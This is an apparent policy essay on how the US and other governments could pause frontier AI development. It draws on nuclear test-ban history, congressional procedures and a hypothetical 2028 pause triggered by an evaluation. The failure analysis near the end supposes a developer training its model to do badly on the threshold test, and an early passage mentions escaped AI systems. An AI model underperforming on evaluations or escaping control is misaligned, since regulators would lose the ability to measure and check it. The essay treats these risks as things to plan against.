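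The hotline is still useful, because a government might retaliate if it mistook an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But the hotline could help only after something had gone wrong.

### How long does a treaty take?

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement, are a discouraging example. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest.

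Some treaties have moved much faster.

| Agreement | Formal start | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Drafting due to take until 2028 | Undecided |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2022 | May 2024 | After five ratifications |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 |
| New START (US and Russia) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |
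| Convention on reporting nuclear accidents | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |

Governments finished the text of the treaty banning nuclear weapons within seven months, largely because every nuclear-armed state stayed out of the negotiations. An AI treaty without the US and China would be just as easy to write but would bind almost no frontier developer.

New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, is a better model because it bound the two countries that mattered. It took 22 months, even though the negotiators could build on an earlier treaty and long experience inspecting each other's missiles. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 36-fold in that time. Any limit chosen at the start of talks would be badly out of date by the end, so negotiators would need to agree on a procedure for changing it.

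The accident convention took about five months because the Chernobyl disaster had just spread radioactive material across Europe. It obliges governments to warn one another but doesn't restrict how they run reactors. A serious AI accident might produce a treaty just as quickly, but it would probably cover warnings rather than the speed of development. For a treaty halting development, governments would have to negotiate the text and build the means of verification before the accident.

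Once signed, a formal treaty still needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and Congress might also have to pass a law before the treaty's limits bound American companies. A president could make a less formal agreement within days, but the next president could drop it just as quickly.

### Whose decision would it be?

If an international agency extended a waiting period, an American who objected could influence it only indirectly. Voters elect a president, who chooses a secretary of state, who instructs an ambassador, who would sit on the board that appoints the agency's director. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that such chains are too long for citizens to control the resulting decisions, and that international bodies should not claim to be democratic.

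*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), by Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik, responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that international bodies can improve democracy at home, for instance by limiting the influence of special interests. That could well apply to AI. Companies can tell Congress that any limit would let China win, and a verified common limit would remove that argument. Legislators would then be freer to choose a slower pace, even though they had given up some control over it.

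Vetoes are a more practical problem. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block action. An AI agency that relied on the council could not punish the US or China, the two leading AI powers. Belfield's chip restrictions would avoid the council but leave enforcement to the few countries that control the supply chain.

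China's participation raises another difficulty, because its citizens cannot vote out the government that would negotiate for them. Democracies have long made arms agreements with such governments, and an agreement without China would leave out America's main rival. Americans could still demand a public text and a vote in Congress on US commitments.

People outside the US and China, who make up about four-fifths of the world's population, would have the least say. In the interview on *AI 2040*, the agreement starts with those two countries and eventually adds every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could use their chip industries to bargain for a seat, but Nigeria and Indonesia have little such leverage. They can speak and vote at the UN, but the panel and the dialogue cannot restrict anyone.

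Belfield's agency would offer countries without frontier developers a share of AI's benefits, much as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't give them any control over the risk. The treaty could also let these countries appoint some of the inspectors. Washington and Beijing might trust those inspectors more than each other's, but the two governments would still choose the speed.

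## What does the history of nuclear test limits show?

Limits on nuclear testing are the closest precedent for rival governments agreeing to slow a dangerous technology. Weapons designers explode a device to find out whether a new warhead works, so limiting tests can slow the development of new weapons. Since 1958, governments have tried an informal pause, three treaties and an act of the US Congress.

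| Limit | First formal step | Agreed or enacted | Took effect | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal moratorium | March 1958 | August 1958 | November 1958 | 7 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | About 8 years |
| 150-kiloton limit | Spring 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 | More than 16 years |
| US testing law | June 1992 | October 1992 | October 1992 | 4 months |
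| Comprehensive ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 32 years so far |

### Fallout and the first pause

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the force its designers expected, and radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that testing harmed people's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

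Strontium-90 from nuclear tests fell on grass, passed through cows into milk, and settled in children's bones and teeth because the body treats it much like calcium. In December 1958 scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Their first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium levels rising through the early 1950s. Later measurements found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. The study didn't show that any child had fallen ill, but parents now had evidence from outside the agency running the tests. In 2001 a US government study tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

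President Dwight Eisenhower worried about America's reputation, telling his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." When the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests, he came under strong pressure to do the same. In August he offered to halt American tests for one year if the other nuclear powers joined. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all rushed to finish their planned tests before the halt began.

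The moratorium had no treaty text, inspectors or penalties. It lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks.

The United States and the Soviet Union held 159 nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958, none in the next two years, and then 244 in 1961 and 1962. Their total from 1959 through 1962 was about three-quarters of what it would have been at the earlier rate. An AI pause could end in a similar rush if companies spent it buying chips and planning experiments.

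### Twenty inspections or three

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect thousands of miles away. Distant instruments may record only a tremor from a test deep underground, and the tremor can look like a small earthquake. Governments could therefore check a ban on atmospheric tests from abroad, but they spent years arguing over how to check a ban on underground ones.

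In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, US Air Force analysts decided that telling tests from earthquakes was much harder than the scientists had thought, but they had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the error took several years to find. Meanwhile, the inflated estimate supported American demands for more inspections.

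The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would usually accept only three. If five of 100 such tremors were secret tests, 20 inspections chosen at random would have a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one, while three would have a 14 per cent chance. American officials later thought that eight to ten would deter cheating, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five.

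Even a gap that small was hard to close because Khrushchev disliked having any inspectors at all. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy also faced opposition from the US military, which wanted to keep testing and whose leaders could have blocked a treaty in the Senate.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already proposed banning only atmospheric tests in September 1961, which would need no inspections. Moscow insisted on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both keener on an agreement. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban the following summer.

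The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that negotiators finished the text in 12 days. They could do so because leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The three governments signed it on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The 12 days understate how long the diplomacy took, since the United States had first suggested a partial ban in 1959.

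### More tests, underground

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the US armed forces, supported the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing. Testing by the United States and the Soviet Union then increased, from a combined average of about 34 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 to about 59 a year from 1964 to 1971. No later year had as many tests as 1962, but about two-thirds of all American tests took place after 1963.

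The treaty stopped the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, which Burr and Montford call a significant public health success. It may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive, as the historian Richard Rhodes argues. But the US State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons".

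An AI limit that covered only pretraining or only public releases could likewise fail to slow development, because companies could continue their other work. Such a limit might still be worth having if it removed a particular danger, as the 1963 treaty did.

In July 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This time they argued over how to measure the explosions. The Senate did not approve the treaty for years amid accusations of Soviet cheating, according to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

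Much of the suspicion came from a difference in geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which added roughly 0.35 to a test's seismic magnitude. In a common formula, magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in an explosion's force, so analysts who ignored the difference would overestimate the force by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal 150-kiloton test could look like an illegal one of 440 kilotons.

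Better seismology gradually settled the argument. In 1986 a private American environmental group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, installed instruments near the Soviet test site. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit, and each government measured an explosion at the other's site. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990. Both countries had said they would respect the limit from 1976, and together they conducted more than 500 tests between then and the end of 1990.

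### Congress sets the terms

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced a new testing moratorium in October 1991, and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union collapsed. President George H. W. Bush did not want to reciprocate. On 4 June 1992 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote*. The Senate passed a stronger version 68 to 26 on 3 August. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported that 17 Republicans voted for it despite Bush's veto threat.

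The sponsors had attached the limit to a bill that funded energy and water projects, including a giant particle accelerator in Bush's home state of Texas. A veto would have cost him that money in an election year, and he reluctantly signed the bill on 2 October, four months after the process began.

The text of the amendment appears in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992). It worked through money, because the government could spend funds on a test only if the law permitted that test. The main terms were specific:

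- No tests could take place before 1 July 1993.
- After that, the government could hold up to five tests in each reporting period, and 15 in all.
- Most had to check a warhead fitted with a modern safety feature, such as an explosive that is hard to set off by accident.
- One test in each period could check reliability, if the president certified that it was vital to national security, and Britain could have one.
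- All underground testing would end after 30 September 1996.

The cap was generous, since the United States held only six tests in 1992. The restrictions on purpose and the end date mattered more. They also addressed the strongest argument for more testing, made by Senator Bennett Johnston, that most American warheads lacked modern safety features. He put a list of 32 accidents on the record. AI companies similarly argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable models.

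In early 1993 every national security agency wanted to carry out the permitted tests, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). The weapons laboratories asked for all 15. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, had no background in nuclear weapons and surprised her staff by refusing to approve the tests until she understood them. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the meeting that followed. Von Hippel attended as an outside expert who opposed testing, so his account isn't neutral.

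O'Leary heard from the laboratories and from four outsiders, including a retired weapons designer who doubted their case. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a safer explosive for submarine missiles, which the navy had already rejected because it could make the warheads heavier. The laboratories also seemed to have no specific worries about reliability. O'Leary concluded that the tests were unnecessary. President Bill Clinton sided with her against his defence secretary and his top general, and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. The government never carried out any of the 15 tests.

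The safety exemption therefore worked because O'Leary, who had the power to refuse, asked independent experts to examine it. An AI law that exempted safety research would need an official with similar power, and experts who didn't work for the AI companies.

The government also compensated the laboratories for the halt in testing. Von Hippel recalls one director saying, in effect, that they could accept a halt if the government paid them as much not to test. The White House set a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories bought powerful computers and lasers to study warheads without exploding them. By 2019 the programme's budget was well above Cold War levels.

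The final law lifts the ban if "a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, so on a literal reading the prohibition ended less than two years after it began. Presidents have kept the moratorium by choice since then. An AI limit with a similar trigger could be just as fragile, because one small foreign developer could end it for everyone by exceeding it.

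### A ban without legal force

The US moratorium helped start negotiations on a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, including those underground. The talks, which required consensus, opened in Geneva in January 1994 and ended in August 1996 without reaching it. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), a blog post from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.

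The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when all 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

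The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Opponents doubted that other countries would comply or that warheads would stay reliable without tests. According to von Hippel, Republican leaders also kept the debate too short for supporters to rally the public.

Yet the treaty has worked better than might be expected of one that is not in force. North Korea is the only country known to have held a nuclear test since 1998, and its last was in 2017. A worldwide network of sensors can already identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the five-kiloton level that the experts discussed in 1958. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

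That gap became a serious problem in 2025. On 29 October, Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered tests of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to prepare options for resuming tests. At the UN that month, the United States voted against the annual resolution supporting the treaty for the first time.

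In February 2026 a US official accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. China called this a lie. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart that day, both far too small for it to identify. The treaty organisation said it could not determine their cause from the data alone. An inspection team might have settled the matter, but nobody can send one because the treaty is not in force.

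No country had openly resumed nuclear testing by 9 October 2026, according to the head of the Arms Control Association in *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The US government had been preparing for several outcomes. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was seeking visits to nuclear sites in both countries.

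Some members of Congress want to strengthen the law. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require 180 days' notice of an explosive test and a further act of Congress to approve it. After a foreign test, approval would need two-thirds of the Senate. This vote would replace the automatic trigger in the 1992 law. Congress would have time to debate, because a full test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare and a simple one six to ten months, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41*.

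### Where AI differs

Congress could stop nuclear tests by refusing to pay for them, because the government owned the weapons and was the laboratories' main customer. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so Congress would have to regulate them directly to stop a training run, although a spending law could stop federal agencies from buying their models.

Paying developers to accept a limit would also be harder. The weapons laboratories lost no customers when testing ended, and most Americans gave up nothing they would notice. A pause in AI development would cost companies sales and delay products that people want.

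By 1992 the United States also had data from more than 1,000 tests, which its scientists could use in computer simulations. A halt to testing preserved that advantage. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in 2025 that new tests would mainly help Russia and China catch up. For the same reason, a freeze is unattractive to countries that are behind, as China is in AI. China and France refused to sign the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere.

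Nuclear explosions are easier to measure than AI training. A seismometer on another continent can record a large underground test, while a training run is hard to identify from outside the data centre. A kiloton was the same amount of explosive energy in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as training methods improve.

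## How could slow and fast institutions be combined?

In 1992 Congress took four months to set the terms for further nuclear tests, and the next year one cabinet secretary could refuse to hold any. Legislators could likewise write an AI law that specifies who may pause development, on what evidence and for how long, and lets officials order a pause within days. The law would also have to prevent officials from keeping the power longer than Congress intended, and make sure they don't leave it unused. Governments already have several legal tools for addressing both problems.

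### Triggers and expiry dates

American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when joblessness rises sharply, and no official has to declare a recession first. Under the standard rule, payments start when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that the share was no longer far enough above its level in the previous two years. The extra benefits were about to stop in many states, so Congress let states include a third year in the comparison.

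A trigger that compared AI progress only with the year before would fail in the same way once rapid progress became normal. It would also need to include a fixed threshold of ability, such as the share of a set of research projects that a model can finish alone. An outside evaluator could run the test, but US courts are wary of letting private bodies use government power, so a public official would probably have to sign the order.

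An order can also carry an end date. On 11 August 2025 President Trump took control of Washington's police under a 1973 law that allows this for up to 30 days in an emergency. Congress did not vote to extend the period, and his control ended on 10 September. But National Guard troops stayed in the city under other powers. An AI law would also have to specify whether, once a pause expired, officials could switch to export controls, which they used in June 2026.

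Legislators may also renew emergency powers too readily. In France, a state of emergency lasts 12 days unless parliament extends it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 votes to 6. Five more extensions kept it in force until November 2017.

### What Congress can no longer do

Congress once had a simpler way to control officials. Nearly 200 laws let one or both chambers cancel an official's decision without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case in which the House had overruled immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

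Because of that ruling, what happens when Congress does nothing is very important. If a pause continued until Congress ended it, a president who supported the pause could veto the bill ending it, and Congress would have to override the veto. If the pause expired unless Congress extended it, either the House or the Senate could end it by refusing to vote on an extension, and the president could usually end it by vetoing the extension. The second design would better protect companies from an endless halt, but it would also make a justified pause easier to lose.

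### Fast-track votes

Congress can set deadlines in advance for voting on a particular question. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains one such timetable. When a member proposes to end a national emergency, a committee has 15 days to report and the chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber follows the same steps. That makes 36 days, before any negotiation over differences between the chambers, which is too slow for a 30-day pause on AI training.

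By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote, but Congress has rarely done so, and the emergencies have continued.

A trade agreement that requires changes to US law takes effect only when Congress passes a bill, which members can consider under fast-track rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019). A vote to extend an AI pause could follow that model, with much shorter deadlines. But either chamber can waive, ignore or repeal its own fast-track rules, according to the same agency's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures*. A deadline therefore puts pressure on party leaders but doesn't guarantee a vote.

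### A package to accept or reject whole

Most members of Congress could agree that the United States had too many military bases and still fight to keep the one in their own district or state. A 1977 law made closures so slow and easy to challenge that it effectively stopped the Pentagon from closing large domestic bases. In 1988 Congress turned to an independent commission.

In the later version of the US military base-closure process, described by the Congressional Research Service (2019), the defence secretary proposes a list of closures and a commission can change it. The president then accepts the whole list or sends it back. Once the president forwards it to Congress, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the entire list by law within 45 days. Congress let all five lists take effect, but grew less willing to hold another round after the cost of the 2005 round rose from $21 billion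 to $35.1 billion. The Pentagon asked for a new round every year from 2013 to 2017 and did not get one.

AI companies would probably lobby over exemptions, much as towns lobbied over military base closures. One company might want its safety research left out of a compute limit, and another might want to protect a product. Every year or two, a commission could put the thresholds, exemptions and conditions for restarting development into one package, so that no company could get the part affecting it removed. The commission would have to do this before an emergency, since the 2005 base closures took about ten years from authorisation to completion.

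| Tool | Example | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extended unemployment benefits | Payments start and stop with the figures |
| Expiring order | Control of Washington's police | The order ends after 30 days |
| Fast-track vote to cancel | National emergencies | The emergency continues |
| Fast-track vote to approve | Trade agreements | The agreement does not take effect |
| Whole package | Base closures | The closures go ahead after 45 days |

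### Rules that move with the frontier

In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollution based on what the cleanest plants already achieved, so Congress did not have to guess how clean a factory could become. For existing plants in large industries, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent.

A fixed threshold can go out of date quickly in AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, though they accept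 that this moves power away from elected legislators.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule updates automatically, because the models that companies may use in research get newer every day. But it limits companies only relative to the frontier, so it does not cap how dangerous the frontier becomes. If all developers sped up together, the models they were allowed to use would also improve faster. Congress would therefore still need a trigger tied to a fixed level of ability.

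### Building the means before the rule

Winter and Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality. It is radical mainly in cost, because governments would spend almost without limit on preparation that would barely slow innovation. They argue that if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost.

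They would start by having companies report test results and security measures to the government and publish less sensitive material. Companies would later submit to audits. Employees could warn officials of a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. The government would also fund CAISI properly and recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had settled on a federal approach.

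*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) contains 23 recommendations, written for the Institute for Progress in response to the AI employees' letter. Under its plan for pacing, officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI misuse, or getting existing AI to more people.

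One of their example thresholds is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. This scenario seemed less hypothetical by December, after the NSA reportedly requested a pause in cryptography research.

The Institute for Progress proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its 2026 budget, and placing some CAISI staff inside AI companies. A consortium of government, industry and charities would develop ways to check how other countries use their chips. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on that problem. Fist and colleagues also propose tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead over China, which they estimate at about eight months.

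Neither plan gives an official the power to order a pause. Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources. Both plans would make a decision to pause better informed, but Congress would still have to authorise the pause.

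### Could preparation do harm?

Preparation can become an excuse for delay, because an agency can always ask for another year to improve its tests. Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of strict limits also need capable institutions, which take years to build. They also argued in April that tougher measures, such as a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That argument looks weaker now. Fist and colleagues reported that New York had paused permits for the largest new data centres by August, and by December a draft bill in Congress would have let officials limit the growth of AI capabilities.

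Congress has dealt with slow agencies before. In 1984 it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the EPA missed the final deadline for a type of waste, companies could no longer bury that waste untreated. The agency issued the last set of standards on that deadline, 8 May 1990. An AI law could similarly impose a 90-day waiting period on every frontier developer if the regulator had not published its thresholds within a year. Companies would then have a reason to help the regulator finish.

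Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objects to any early government action. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding once the people want something. This is a fair argument against guessing what the public will want, but it is less persuasive against training staff and writing procedures, because a government without these would react late or badly.

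Misuse is the more serious worry. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian may expect the government to overuse any tool it is given. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians, and point out that most of their measures only gather information or build expertise. Marsh accepts that more AI talent in government could help a president concentrate power, but considers this a minor drawback. A reader of Bullock's article wrote that it is hard to build an expert staff because the Supreme Court had just allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

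Fist and colleagues have doubts about both the preparation for pacing and its result. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they wrote that they weren't certain pacing would do more good than harm, given the risk of badly designed regulation.

Information can be misused, since a president who knew which company had the best unreleased model could pressure that company. But current law doesn't prevent misuse either. The administration used an old export power to suspend Fable 5 without a published standard. A narrow power with written conditions and an end date would probably be safer, as long as Congress barred officials from using the broader export power for the same purpose.

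### A pause in March 2028

Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2027. It covers all frontier developers, puts evaluators inside their companies, and sets a threshold that a model crosses if it can finish half of a secret set of week-long AI research projects without help. The government also convenes a citizens' assembly on acceptable risk.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The assembly reports |
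| 6 March | An evaluator finds that a new model finishes 60 per cent of the projects, up from 20 per cent for the previous model |
| 9 March | The regulator repeats the test, orders a 30-day pause and notifies allied governments |
| 20 March | The regulator publishes its review and asks for 90 more days |
| 24 March | The House votes for the extension |
| 27 March | The Senate agrees, and Congress sends the resolution to the president |
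| 8 April | The pause ends unless the resolution has become law |
| 7 July | The extension ends |

The president's role determines most of these dates. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the president does nothing while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law. Congress must therefore finish by 27 March to prevent a president from delaying the bill past the deadline. If Congress gets a week, the regulator has 11 days for its review. METR can take that long to measure one model, so the regulator would need its tests and staff ready beforehand.

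The pause stops every frontier developer from training more capable models or doing research with models above the threshold. Developers can still serve customers with existing models and do safety work. If the pause applied only to the developer that made the discovery, others would learn to keep evaluators away from their best models.

The assembly does not judge the test. Suppose its members had said they would accept a delay of up to six months if existing medical uses continued. They also wanted two independent teams to confirm, before work resumed, that a developer could shut down its model. The regulator uses those conditions to decide when to lift the pause, and must explain any departure from them. The 30 days and the extension total 120 days, which is within the assembly's six-month limit.

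The US government notifies the nine other members of an international network of government AI institutes, including Britain, Japan and the EU. American developers use data centres abroad, so these governments can help check that nobody has moved a training run overseas. The US also notifies China through the channel that the two governments agreed in 2026.

### Where the plan could fail

Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed the threshold. If the regulator tested 24 harmless models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Requiring a second test to agree would cut this to about 6 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. A flaw in the research projects would affect both tests. The regulator should therefore be able to end a pause the day it finds an error.

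A company might also hide its model, or train it to do badly on the test. Evaluators would need records of how the company uses its chips, and employees would need protection if they reported a secret project. California's law protects only employees whose jobs involve catastrophic risk, according to Winter and Bullock. Neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-ins, according to the Institute for Progress.

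A judge could suspend the pause order within hours, and an emergency suspension can last 14 days, nearly half the pause, before a full hearing. Congress could send all challenges to one appeals court, as it did in its 2024 law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. An AI trigger would fail in the same way if a president ordered officials to ignore it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting companies that obeyed a pause sue those that didn't.

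If the House and Senate could not agree, the pause would lapse on 8 April and companies could resume training, even though the regulator had confirmed the danger. Congress could write a milder fallback into the original law, such as a 60-day waiting period before any company used an above-threshold model for research, so that a deadlock would slow development without stopping it.

Foreign developers would keep working during the pause. If China continued at full speed, a 120-day pause would use up half of an eight-month American lead, or all of a four-month lead. Foreign spies could also learn from the notices that a company had something worth stealing, so the notices should announce the pause without describing the model. If a Chinese developer reached the same threshold, the regulator might need to end the pause early. Doing so should require evidence and a decision by a named official,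 unlike the automatic trigger in the 1992 nuclear test law.
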